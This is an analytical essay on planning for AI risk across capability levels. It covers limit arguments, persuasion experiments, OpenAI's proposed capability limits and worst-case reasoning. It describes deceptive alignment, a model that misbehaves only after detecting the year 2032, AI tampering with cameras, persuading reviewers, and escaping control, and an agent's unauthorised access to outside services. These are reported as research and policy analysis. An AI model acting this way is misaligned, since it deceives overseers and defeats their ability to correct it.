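MIRI thinks the outcome of facing a mind much smarter than ours is predictable, though it accepts critics' frequent objection that nobody can know in detail what such a mind would do. Yudkowsky has long used chess to make this argument. Anyone who could predict each of Stockfish's moves could play as well as Stockfish by making the moves they predicted. A weaker player therefore can't predict every move, but can still predict losing. MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, who extends the comparison to the whole world as "a larger chess board".

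Chess ratings predict a player's expected score without any information about the moves. A player rated d points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 800 points, this is 100/101, or about 99%.

It does contain d, which comes from the results of many earlier games, all with the same rules and a roughly fair starting position. Nobody has a record like this for contests between people and a superintelligence. MIRI relies instead on comparisons, such as a twenty-first-century army fighting an eleventh-century one. These make it plausible that a large enough advantage in technology would be decisive, but they don't show how much intelligence a system needs to gain that advantage, or how quickly it could do so.

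Predicting that the stronger player will win also requires knowing what that player wants. The rules of chess settle this, but nobody knows what an AI's goals will be. MIRI replies that not knowing the details doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as not knowing the winning lottery numbers doesn't give a ticket a 50% chance. It argues that most possible goals leave no room for people, so most of the possible outcomes are bad.

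This is a good answer to anyone who finds ignorance reassuring. But developers aim for particular goals rather than drawing them at random from all possible goals, so the danger depends on how far they miss and whether the miss is fatal. MIRI expects a fatal miss, whereas Steinhardt's point about natural generalisation gives some reason to expect smaller misses. Thinking about an ideal agent can't settle this, because the answer depends on how real training works.

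### Where the danger begins

A successful limit argument may show that there is some level of capability above which a certain danger exists. Even this conclusion requires the further assumption that the danger doesn't depend on powers that only an ideal system could have.

An agent with unlimited computing power could break most modern ciphers by trying every key, but no machine that anyone could build could do this for a 256-bit key. Such a key has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about 10^59 seconds to try them all, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. A clever system might instead find a flaw in the cipher or steal the key, but that claim needs its own evidence.

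The dangers that MIRI describes don't obviously require unlimited computing power. MIRI imagines a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, or about two centuries of thinking per week. If such a system would be dangerous, then c* is no higher than that system's capability, and it could be far lower.

A proof that danger exists at some high level of capability doesn't establish how soon a planner must act. Suppose, on an invented scale, that today's systems are at level 10 and gain 5 points a year, and that a limit argument proves there is a danger at level 100. The level at which the danger first appears, c*, could still be 15 or 95. If c* is 15, the danger is one year away, and a safeguard with a lead time of three years is already too late. If c* is 95, the danger is seventeen years away, and work on the safeguard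 could wait fourteen years.

A single number also doesn't show which abilities arrive first. Genewein and colleagues point out that real systems can be far above people at some tasks and below them at others, even if an overall score rises smoothly. For example, a system near the limit might be able to both find and repair every flaw in a piece of software. Software may become safer on the way to that point if AI learns to repair flaws before it is much good at finding new ones, but attackers may have the advantage for several years if it gets good at finding them first. A limit argument applies equally to both cases, so planners can't use it to decide which one to prepare for.

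Arguments about the limit of capability also don't show how long AI will take to approach that limit, and therefore whether there will be time to learn from weaker systems first. MIRI writes that AI usually surpasses people at a skill soon after acquiring it, and Go supports this. Progress in chess was slower. A computer first beat a grandmaster in a tournament game in 1988, but none won a match against the world champion until 1997. Both games have the same limit, perfect play, so the limit can't explain the difference in speed.

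Persuasion also fits the pattern poorly so far, because AI's lead over champion debaters is modest and comes from longer, faster replies. AI may soon pull much further ahead, or people's reluctance to change their minds may put the limit not far above the champions.

### When safety at the limit carries down

Some people use limit arguments to reassure, and those arguments need the same care. A defence that holds against the best possible attacker also holds against every weaker one, as long as the weaker attacker has no extra options. The one-time pad, a cipher with a random key as long as the message, is an example. If the users keep the key secret and never reuse it, even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns nothing about what the message says, so a real one doesn't either. But a proof that an ideal system couldn't escape from a sealed computer doesn't apply to a mediocre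 system with an internet connection. Whether to demand defences that hold against the best possible attacker is a question about worst-case assumptions.

If a system at the limit of capability is safe because of its skill, it doesn't follow that weaker systems are safe. A perfect driver never hits anyone by accident, but a learner might. Similarly, an ideal assistant with good goals would foresee that a certain command would wipe a hospital's records, but a weaker assistant with equally good goals might miss this and run it.

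A system can be most dangerous at intermediate levels of capability. Suppose operating a power grid takes level 40 and foreseeing how the grid could fail takes level 60. Below 40, nobody can use the system to operate the grid, and above 60, a well-meaning system would avoid the accident. Between 40 and 60, it can black out a country by mistake. This kind of danger has no capability level c* above which it persists, so someone who looked only at the limit of capability would miss it.

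### Losing with perfect play

Even a perfect player loses from a bad enough position. In one simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose there are 20 counters and a superintelligence has to move first. A child can beat it by always taking enough counters to make the total for their two turns four. After each of the child's turns the pile is down to 16, then 12, 8, 4 and finally nothing. The superintelligence can't avoid this, because the child has a winning reply to every move.

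But the child has to get every reply right, because after a single mistake the superintelligence can use the child's rule to win. If each reply has a 90% chance of being correct, the child has a 0.9^5, or about 59%, chance of making the five correct replies needed with 20 counters. With 100 counters the child needs 25 correct replies, and the chance falls to about 7%. A strong position therefore protects a weaker player much better in a short contest than in one with many decisions.

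MIRI also replies that outmanoeuvring a smarter opponent is harder in real life than in chess because real life offers many more options. The child's victory depends on a complete list of legal moves. Outside the game, the superintelligence could distract the child, bribe the referee or bring more counters. People who judge that an AI is in a losing position are usually considering only the moves they know about. MIRI adds that an AI could prepare many attempts at once and would need only one to work.

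The number of options matters, but so does how much they depend on each other. If an AI had 100 independent ways to take control, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But if all of them required the AI to get a copy of itself onto outside computers, preventing that would stop all 100. RAND's list of four things an AI would need on any route to human extinction is an attempt to find such shared requirements.

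People also have more options in the real world than in a board game, and they make some of their choices before the AI can act. They decide what a new system can access, how long it runs and who checks its work, which is rather like choosing the number of counters before a game starts. That advantage shrinks each time they connect the system to something else because it is useful there.

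## What follows from arguments about the levels in between

A planner considering a system that a company might build in the next few years can describe it with a capability profile instead of a single score for overall ability. The profile lists which tasks the system can do, how reliably and how fast it does them, how many copies can run at once, and what those copies can access. The planner then asks what harm such a system would make possible.

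### Building a capability profile

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, suggested measuring an AI system's ability by how long humans would need to do the same tasks. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task, such as an hour for a one-hour AGI or a year for a one-year AGI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

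People can picture each point on this scale, which makes it easier to use than an abstract score. But the scale describes performance on "most tasks", and the dangerous task may be an exception. A system could do worse on most tasks than experts given an hour, yet match a month of expert work at finding flaws in software. So the planner also has to assess how well the system performs each step of the particular threat model.

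Reliability matters because errors accumulate. If a plan has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole plan with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If ten copies can try independently and one success is enough, the chance of success rises to about 99%. An unreliable system can therefore be dangerous where failed attempts have no consequences, such as when an attacker tests break-in methods on a private copy of the target's software. It's less dangerous where the first failure alerts the defenders.

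Speed and the number of copies can matter more than skill. Suppose, using invented figures, that a skilled human scammer talks to ten people a day and deceives one in twenty, or one person every two days. An AI system deceives only one person in a thousand, but it runs as 10,000 copies that each hold 100 conversations a day, so it deceives 1,000 people a day. The AI is fifty times less skilled but has 2,000 times as many victims. If phone companies and messaging services then block 99% of its messages, the number of victims falls to ten a day, even though the system is as skilled as before.

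Planners also need to make assumptions about the world in which an AI with a given profile would arrive. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recommended "nearcasting" in *AI Strategy Nearcasting* (2022). This means answering strategic questions about very powerful AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's. Planners can then use known facts about which companies are in the lead, what the law requires and how banks check payments, without first forecasting how these will change.

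Planners make this assumption for convenience, and it becomes less accurate the further ahead they look. It is least accurate where AI itself changes the world, for instance by finding and repairing most of the flaws in widely used software. Nearcasting is probably best used for the next level or two of capability, and redone each time conditions change.

### Ordinary harms may come first

The best-known argument for planning at these levels came from Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, he argued that before any AI system can build the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's scenarios, earlier systems will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have greatly sped up human research and development.

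If this is right, molecular machines are a poor thing to plan around, even if a superintelligence could build them. A weaker system that takes control by hacking, fraud and paying people would come first. If nothing goes wrong at that stage, AI-assisted research will have changed both the dangers and the defences by the time the exotic abilities exist. Christiano's point implies that the danger would come sooner, so it isn't reassuring.

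There are early, mild signs of both of Christiano's possibilities. The Greek technology outlet Infocom, citing TechCrunch, describes an OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot service during a training task, causing users' images to leak, and mentions unauthorised access to government websites. These are ordinary computer security failures that required no new science. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in November 2026 that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's latest models. Neither development is close to killing anyone or transforming research, so they support the order of events Christiano expected much more than the scale.

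His argument also assumes that abilities arrive gradually enough for earlier systems to matter. If a company went from harmless systems to an overwhelming one in a single step, there would be no intermediate systems to pose the more mundane dangers.

Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog post written when GPT-4 was the leading model, gives two other reasons to study AI that only modestly exceeds people at almost all economically important tasks. The first is that people need to know how to manage systems smarter than themselves by the time the first such systems arrive, long before any godlike ones do. The second is that people will get practice and helpers during this period, and perhaps some alarming accidents serious enough to prompt action but still allow recovery. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has likewise complained that debates about AI risk neglect what lies between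 the extremes.

The post predicts that this period will be messy and last years, if not decades, mainly because training experiments need expensive hardware however clever the researcher is. But the size of a superintelligent researcher's advantage at developing AI is uncertain. It might be a factor of three if progress consists of many small successes that each need experiments, or a factor of a thousand if people keep missing breakthroughs that the existing data would already support. The post recommends preparing for both possibilities.

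### Is there a useful middle range?

Many plans for the middle period rely on AI systems to help with alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. These plans need systems that are capable enough to help but not capable enough to escape human control. Joe Rogero of MIRI argued in 2025 that the range of capability that meets both conditions is narrow at best and may not exist.

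Rogero argues that an AI that can solve alignment has to understand how a mind resolves conflicting goals and instructions, and that it will spend the equivalent of years thinking about this. An AI that good at understanding motives will work out its own. If developers have not yet solved alignment, those motives will differ from what the developers wanted, and the AI will have reason to resist correction just when it has the skill to do so. Even if a safe range exists in principle, Rogero thinks that developers can't aim for it with today's tools, and that companies racing each other would not stop within it.

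Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research whose proposals Rogero was criticising, replied that he had never relied on the AI being ignorant of its own motives. Developers might get useful work out of an AI that knows its goals differ from theirs, by restricting what it can do and checking what it produces. Greenblatt also thinks it may be much easier to align a system only slightly better than top human experts than a wildly superhuman one. Such a system could take over the task of aligning its successors without a perfect grasp of human values, as long as it doesn't plot against its developers and really tries to help, even with work they can't easily check.

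Greenblatt also conceded that developers can't hand over all safety research to AIs too weak to rebel, because an AI trusted with that much would almost by definition be able to take over if it wanted to. He expects weaker AIs to do a lot of work under supervision, and responsibility then to pass to stronger ones that people have good reason to trust. Rogero doubts this handover would work, because he thinks partial progress on alignment makes powerful systems hardly any safer until the problem is nearly solved.

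These disagreements are easier to separate with some invented numbers. Suppose AI becomes really useful for safety research at level 50, could escape human control at level 70, and gains 5 levels a year. The middle range then lasts four years. If AI doubles the speed of its own development, the range lasts two years. If AI becomes that useful only at level 75, there is no middle range.

Both ends of the range can move, however. Better monitoring and tighter access raise the level of capability a system would need to escape. Giving AI easier jobs, such as running experiments that people designed, lowers the level it needs to be useful. Much of Greenblatt's reply describes ways to widen the range. Rogero's argument is strongest for the hardest part of the work, finding ideas that human researchers have failed to find, because usefulness and danger probably require the same abilities there.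 A middle range seems likely to exist for some safety work but not all of it.

Even a wide range of intermediate levels helps only if there is enough time to learn from them, and if systems at one level are similar enough to those at the next for the lessons to carry over. Either condition can fail without the other. A developer might have three years to develop excellent tests on systems that don't hide anything, then find the tests useless on the first system that hides something. Or a safeguard might carry over perfectly but take two years to build when the next level is six months away.

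### Steady averages and sudden jumps

The evidence about how much time remains is mixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch found that the best score had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the 15 it had found earlier. A straight line drawn through the index in 2024 would have predicted later scores fairly well.

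Results from a single test, ARC-AGI-3, give a very different impression. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules. People can solve all of them. The best AI system scored about 0.5% at release. Less than six months later, the foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These results are compatible. If 100 skills each went from useless to excellent overnight, one per week, the average would rise smoothly for nearly two years although no single skill did. So a steady index is decent evidence that the overall pace hasn't changed, but weak evidence that a particular dangerous ability will arrive gradually. Its points also have no fixed meaning outside the tests. A rise of 14 points could include the step that makes some attack practical, or could come entirely from skills that nobody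 would use for harm.

Steady improvement in an underlying ability can also make a score jump. Suppose a test requires ten correct steps in a row and gives no partial credit. A system that gets each step right 60% of the time passes 0.6% of the time. At 95% per step, it passes 60% of the time. The Second Thoughts post describes a similar effect in ordinary work, where a weaker programmer's plan has twice as many steps and each step takes twice as long, so the project takes four times as long. Because small differences in ability multiply in this way, a task can go from hopeless to easy within one generation of AI.

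Whether the jump is an illusion in this sense hardly matters to a planner. If an attack also needs ten steps in a row, the harm jumps along with the score. The ARC test consists of puzzles, though, so the result doesn't show that any such attack became possible. The score also depends on the software around the model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory of earlier steps. A planner who tests a model with the wrong setup can badly underestimate it.

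OpenAI has since published a third kind of evidence. In November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, disclosed how well the company's models predict text and proposed that developers use this measure to compare their models. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The measure, log-perplexity, is

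L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p), summed over the N tokens of a text

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that predicted everything with certainty would score 0.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal. After OpenAI upgraded a model that scored about 0.76, it began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics, one after another. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 40% at 0.91 to 47% at 0.76. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the difference of 0.15 per token adds up to 15, so the better model gives the actual passage a probability about three million (e^15) times higher.

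Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 on this measure, but he admits that he doesn't know what they will be and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Commenting on the figures, Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which values.

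The curve is also less steady than planners would like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models still improved enormously, because OpenAI got better at what it does after this first stage of training, including teaching models to reason before they answer. Since GPT-5.3, the curve has fallen steeply. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its shape is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible because the sample of text was small.

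The evidence on time mildly favours those who plan for the levels in between. Progress on broad measures has been fast but regular enough to leave months or years between levels, although Pachocki, the head of research at a leading company, thinks that AI-assisted research could bring an "avalanche" of advances as soon as 2027. The evidence on similarity favours the sceptics. Pachocki expects current methods of checking whether a model is aligned to get worse over the next few models, as models become more aware of being tested. MIRI predicts the same failure from its argument about the limit.

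The exchange between Rogero and Greenblatt included a proposal for learning about the next level early. A developer could deliberately train a system for one dangerous ability, such as persuasion, and see whether it becomes dangerous. If it doesn't, a system of the same design and size trained for other purposes is unlikely to have the ability by accident. The test fails if the system hides what it can do, and its result would not apply to the next design.

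### Persuasion, from mind control to long messages

OpenAI's persuasion thresholds show how much a planner's choice of level matters. The December 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework set the Critical threshold at a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. The High threshold, one level down, was a model as persuasive as someone who might become a national leader through charisma.

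The Critical threshold describes something near the idealised limit. Reaching it would be alarming, but a company that watches only for that will see nothing until very late. The High threshold seems more realistic, but nobody knows how many points a charismatic leader would move someone on a scale of agreement in a private text conversation. Both thresholds also leave out how many people the model can talk to and why they would listen, which account for much of the difference between an AI and a gifted speaker.

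After OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues provided the kind of measurements that the thresholds had lacked. They compared several groups of human persuaders with AI in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in listeners' agreement, in points out of 100 | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
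| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, after a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with access to the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

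The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI systems in the same experiment. As part of the coaching, debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their improvement was still too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates of an individual's effect was higher than the AI average.

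The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, so the lead seems to have come from how much the AI said. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This compares only thirteen group averages, and talkative persuaders may differ in other ways, so the figure doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. Still, a company running a chatbot could limit the speed and length of its replies.

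More worryingly, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

The researchers also tested whether AI could get people to give money. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. When the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

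These results fall far short of OpenAI's old Critical threshold, so they don't show that OpenAI was wrong to stop watching for an irresistible persuader. Giving up 21 pence of an unexpected pound to help children is a real action, but it's a long way from acting against one's natural interest. The participants had also signed up for an online study and agreed to talk. Still, the results show that a system well below the threshold can outdo the professionals whom campaigns and charities employ, in a tiny fraction of the time.

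The harm this profile allows depends on access. Suppose a company quietly slants the political answers of a popular chatbot, and one voter in ten has a long conversation with it about the issue. The average shift across all voters is 0.1 × 12.9, or about 1.3 points, six times the shift from the campaign that texted strangers. If the effect fades as it did in the follow-up, about 0.2 points remain, but people who use a chatbot every week could have the conversation again. Nobody has measured the effect of repeated conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that build persuasive AI could gain influence simply by deciding which positions it will argue for.

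An AI that wanted to influence its reviewers could easily reach them. Suppose five reviewers must all approve an AI's proposal, all five start out opposed, and the AI independently persuades each with a probability of 48%, the share of opponents who switched sides in the experiments. It would persuade all five only 2.5% of the time, but at least one of them 96% of the time, so letting any single reviewer approve a proposal would be a bad mistake. The 48% figure comes from ordinary people discussing British policy, and trained reviewers may be harder to persuade. But the five may also read the same arguments and talk to each other, in which case the chance of persuading all of them is higher than 2.5%.

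In May 2026, OpenAI returned to persuasion in its governance framework, under the new name "harmful manipulation". Persuasion is harmful manipulation when it works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. An AI that changes minds by listing many accurate facts may be very persuasive but hardly manipulative. Planners now need tests that measure how often a model manipulates people unprompted, as well as how well the manipulation works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that earlier persuasion experiments don't track how often models use manipulative tactics, or whether those tactics are what changes people's beliefs and behaviour. It adds that most of those experiments concern public policy and Western participants.

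### Stopping at a chosen level

OpenAI has proposed controlling how fast AI passes through the middle levels, a speed that planners usually treat as something they have to predict. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026, calls for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

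The main reason given for the proposal is that even a system that fully shares human intentions could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Infocom reported on 1 December that OpenAI thinks society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the limit could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

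OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to be whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. One current method is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki gives a successor to this method as an example of what developers might have to achieve before going further.

The proposal has an advantage over planning for one danger at a time. A developer who doesn't know which abilities will appear next can't write a threat model for each of them, but can still agree to stop until monitoring improves. The proposal would also answer part of Rogero's objection, because companies that had all agreed to stop would not race through the middle range. The agreement would have to include every company near the front. OpenAI says that its pause in September, when it halted training and testing of its most capable models, hurt its competitive position, and gives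 this as a reason for common standards.

Measurement is the weak point of these limits. OpenAI wants to base them on perplexity together with other evaluations, but perplexity doesn't compare AI with people. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces Pachocki's own list of its problems. Developers use different test data, the number doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest possible score, so progress will seem to slow near that floor while small gains bring larger leaps in ability. Perplexity also doesn't capture the improvement from teaching a model to reason. A limit based on it alone would have allowed almost everything that happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

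Davidmanheim noted another problem with comparing companies, which is that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, and this lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. The model that divides the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.90, and the one that divides it into 125 scores 0.72. A limit at 0.75 would stop the second model and allow the first. People at OpenAI replied that adjusting for this is easy and that they hadn't yet made a specific proposal. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion.

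Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, raised two problems that are harder to fix. A developer could probably stay within the limit by making a model's perplexity worse without harming the abilities that matter. And while a company keeps its models within the limit, its researchers keep finding better training methods, so a rival who stole those methods could quickly cross the limit. He would rather cap the computing power developers use.

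OpenAI's text also does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have, as Infocom notes. The perplexity figures published so far come from tests on the company's internal code, which outsiders can't check.

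## When to assume the worst

Even a detailed capability profile leaves a planner unsure of some things, such as whether a system will hide its abilities or whether reviewers will notice a harmful plan. The planner can respond by making a worst-case assumption, planning as if an uncertain matter will turn out as badly as it can. Whether this makes sense depends on the planner's reason for doing it.

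In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) distinguishes six reasons for assuming the worst that people often confuse, including two he had just noticed himself confusing. Different evidence would refute each reason, so the objection that a scenario is far-fetched may refute one and barely affect another.

| Reason to assume the worst | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|
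| Something is searching for your weak point | Nothing is searching, there is no weak point, or it is too hard to find |
| Most of the options are bad | The process that picks an option picks good ones often enough |
| A solution to the hardest case covers easier ones | The hardest case has no solution, or none that anyone could afford |
| Effort counts most in the worse cases | Those cases are too improbable, or too hopeless, for effort to matter |
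| Many small failures add up | The failures share a cause that one measure can remove, or are much rarer than the planner thought |
| Planners are usually too optimistic | The same planners' earlier forecasts came out about right |

Mary Phuong, an AI researcher who made suggestions on the essay, reduced the list to two questions. The first is when to believe that things will go badly. It covers a search for weak points, mostly bad options and a habit of optimism. The second is when to work on the cases where things go badly, however likely they are. It covers solving the hardest case and putting effort where it matters most. Small failures fall under both questions, because together they may be a reason to expect trouble even if each one is unlikely.

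An engineer can design a building for a fire with one exit blocked without predicting that an exit will be blocked. A planner who confuses preparing for a scenario with predicting it may start to believe in a scenario that was only useful to work on, or may drop useful work because the scenario is improbable.

### When something is searching

Suppose one in a million possible actions would be disastrous. A system that picks 1,000 actions at random has about a 0.1% chance of picking a disastrous one. A hostile AI that looks through ten million actions and can recognise the disastrous ones should find about ten. Its chance of finding none is e^(−10), or less than one in 20,000.

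Precautions also work differently in the two cases. If the developer blocks 90% of the disastrous actions, the random system's risk falls to 0.01%, but the search through ten million actions still succeeds 63% of the time, and a search ten times as long almost always does. This is why Shlegeris thinks that removing only some of a hostile AI's options achieves little.

A skilled searcher doesn't have to try every option. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, describes a program that accepts any of about 10^2,400 possible inputs, of which 10^100 make it misbehave. Someone trying a billion random inputs a second wouldn't hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might work one out in an afternoon. However, understanding how a well-made cipher works doesn't help an attacker much to find the key.

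A search can turn up rare cases even when the searcher isn't hostile. In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant considers numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. A single draw has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of landing more than four standard deviations above the average, but the largest of a million draws almost always lands that high. Similarly, a company that trains a hundred versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score may have picked the version that is best at passing the test rather than the safest one.

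### Training is mostly not an adversary

The mistake Shlegeris caught himself making was about training. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers in many small steps that improve its score. This may produce a hostile model, but no part of the process is designed to find one.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) explains how a hostile model could survive training. In its example, developers want a robot to go to corner A of a grid, but the robot's own goal is corner B. The robot makes five trips, and the developers can correct it only after the first two. If it heads straight for B, they change its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two trips, it can go to B on the other three. A robot that understood this would pretend to share the developers' goal, which the paper calls deceptive alignment.

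Some researchers argue that there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to genuine alignment, because most goals that fit the training data differ from the intended goal elsewhere. They add that deception takes extra computation, which could make training less likely to produce it, and they describe their analysis as speculative. Their argument concerns how common bad models are among those that training might find. As Shlegeris notes, if half of those models were safe, people would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

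Suppose, using invented figures, that training has a 1% chance of producing a hostile model, and that such a model would have ten ways past the safeguards and would find any that remained open. Blocking nine of the ten leaves the risk of a breach at 1%, while a change in training that halves the chance of a hostile model cuts it to 0.5%. A planner who assumes the worst about training will wrongly reject that change because a hostile model is still possible. The opposite mistake is to assume that a hostile model would choose its actions at random, and to be reassured because few of the possible actions would be disastrous.

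Some evidence suggests that training resembles sampling. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained small neural networks between 10,000 and a million times each from random starting points, and counted how often they gave the same answers to a set of test questions. They compared these counts with an estimate of how often networks with random settings that fitted the training data would give those answers. The two agreed closely, with smaller differences that depended on the training method. Some sets of answers were hundreds of orders of magnitude more probable than others. These networks sorted items such as handwritten digits and film reviews into two classes, so the result is weak evidence about a large model trained to carry out long tasks.

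The lopsidedness is a problem for arguments based on the number of bad options. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope apply the same reasoning to a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 examples. Almost every rule that fits those examples gets most other sums wrong, so counting predicts that the network will fail on new sums, but such networks do learn to generalise. Researchers have also deliberately built networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on anything else. Ordinary training misses these networks, even though they often lie close to the good ones it finds.

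However, a network that can't add fails its first test on new sums, and people have spent decades choosing methods that avoid such failures. A deceptive model would pass its tests, so developers have had no comparable chance to learn which methods avoid producing one. Belrose and Pope show that counting possibilities is a poor way to forecast, but they don't show that deceptive models are rare.

The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* uses an old puzzle to explain the problem with these arguments. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, and then a random line is drawn across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if its two ends are random points on the circle, 1/2 if it crosses a random radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until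 someone says how the line is picked, and the same is true of picking an AI's goals at random. In the discussion below the post, its writer accepts that counting provides some evidence, but says the evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers train these systems. That seems about right, and it suggests that judging which goals an AI is likely to have depends mostly on studying what training produces.

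Training can be more like an adversary in two cases. First, training favors whatever scores well, so if a model can earn higher scores by fooling the people who grade its answers, a planner should expect training to produce answers that fool them. Second, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a deceptive model might interfere with its own training, for instance by performing worse whenever its goal starts to change. This can happen only if a deceptive model has already appeared.

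Sampling is also reassuring only while conditions stay the same. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests before then would find nothing wrong, no matter how many were run.

### Solving the hardest case first

Cryptographers developed ways to send private messages on the assumption that an eavesdropper reads every one. Usually nobody is listening, but a method that works with an eavesdropper also works without one, whereas a method designed for no eavesdropper may not work if there is one. Cryptographers also try not to guess what the eavesdropper will do, because a defence designed for one tactic may fail against another. They assume only that the eavesdropper has limited computing power.

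In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a programmer who worries that someone will steal a file of passwords might encrypt it and hide the key, then encrypt and hide that key too. A better programmer stores only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can use to check a login but can't feasibly unscramble. Stealing the file then achieves much less, and security no longer depends on hiding it well. Yudkowsky similarly argues that developers should build self-improving AI to stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person's approval. If this works, the speed of improvement doesn't matter, so they don't have to guess it.

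Christiano took a similar approach to research in *My research methodology* (2021). He would think of a way to train AI, then look for any plausible story in which the resulting system deceives people and resists correction. In one method, an AI predicts what cameras would show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos. In Christiano's story, the AI finds a plan to tamper with the cameras so that they show something people like. He didn't know whether or when this would happen, but the story was enough to keep him looking for a better method.

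Thinking of a story in which a method fails is often faster than finding out how real systems behave, and a method that works in every such story might also work for AI that nobody can yet describe. Christiano rejects stories that contradict known facts. For example, he rejected one in which an AI simulated the physical world in fine detail, including the computer running the simulation, which is impossible.

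The main risk of assuming the worst is that the hardest case has no solution. If new data can differ from old data in any way, no method of prediction beats guessing, so a researcher has to choose what to assume the worst about. Christiano put the chance of finding a method that works even in his worst-case stories at 25–50%, and named feasibility as one of his biggest concerns. He thought even a failed search would probably reveal simple cases in which misalignment seems inevitable, and he wanted experiments to continue alongside the search.

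Even in cryptography, experts disagree about how much mathematical proofs of security achieve. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that such proofs are often of limited relevance to the field, and Goldreich (2006) replied that their claims were "utterly wrong". A proof covers only the attacks its assumptions allow, and real attackers may use others.

### Where effort counts most

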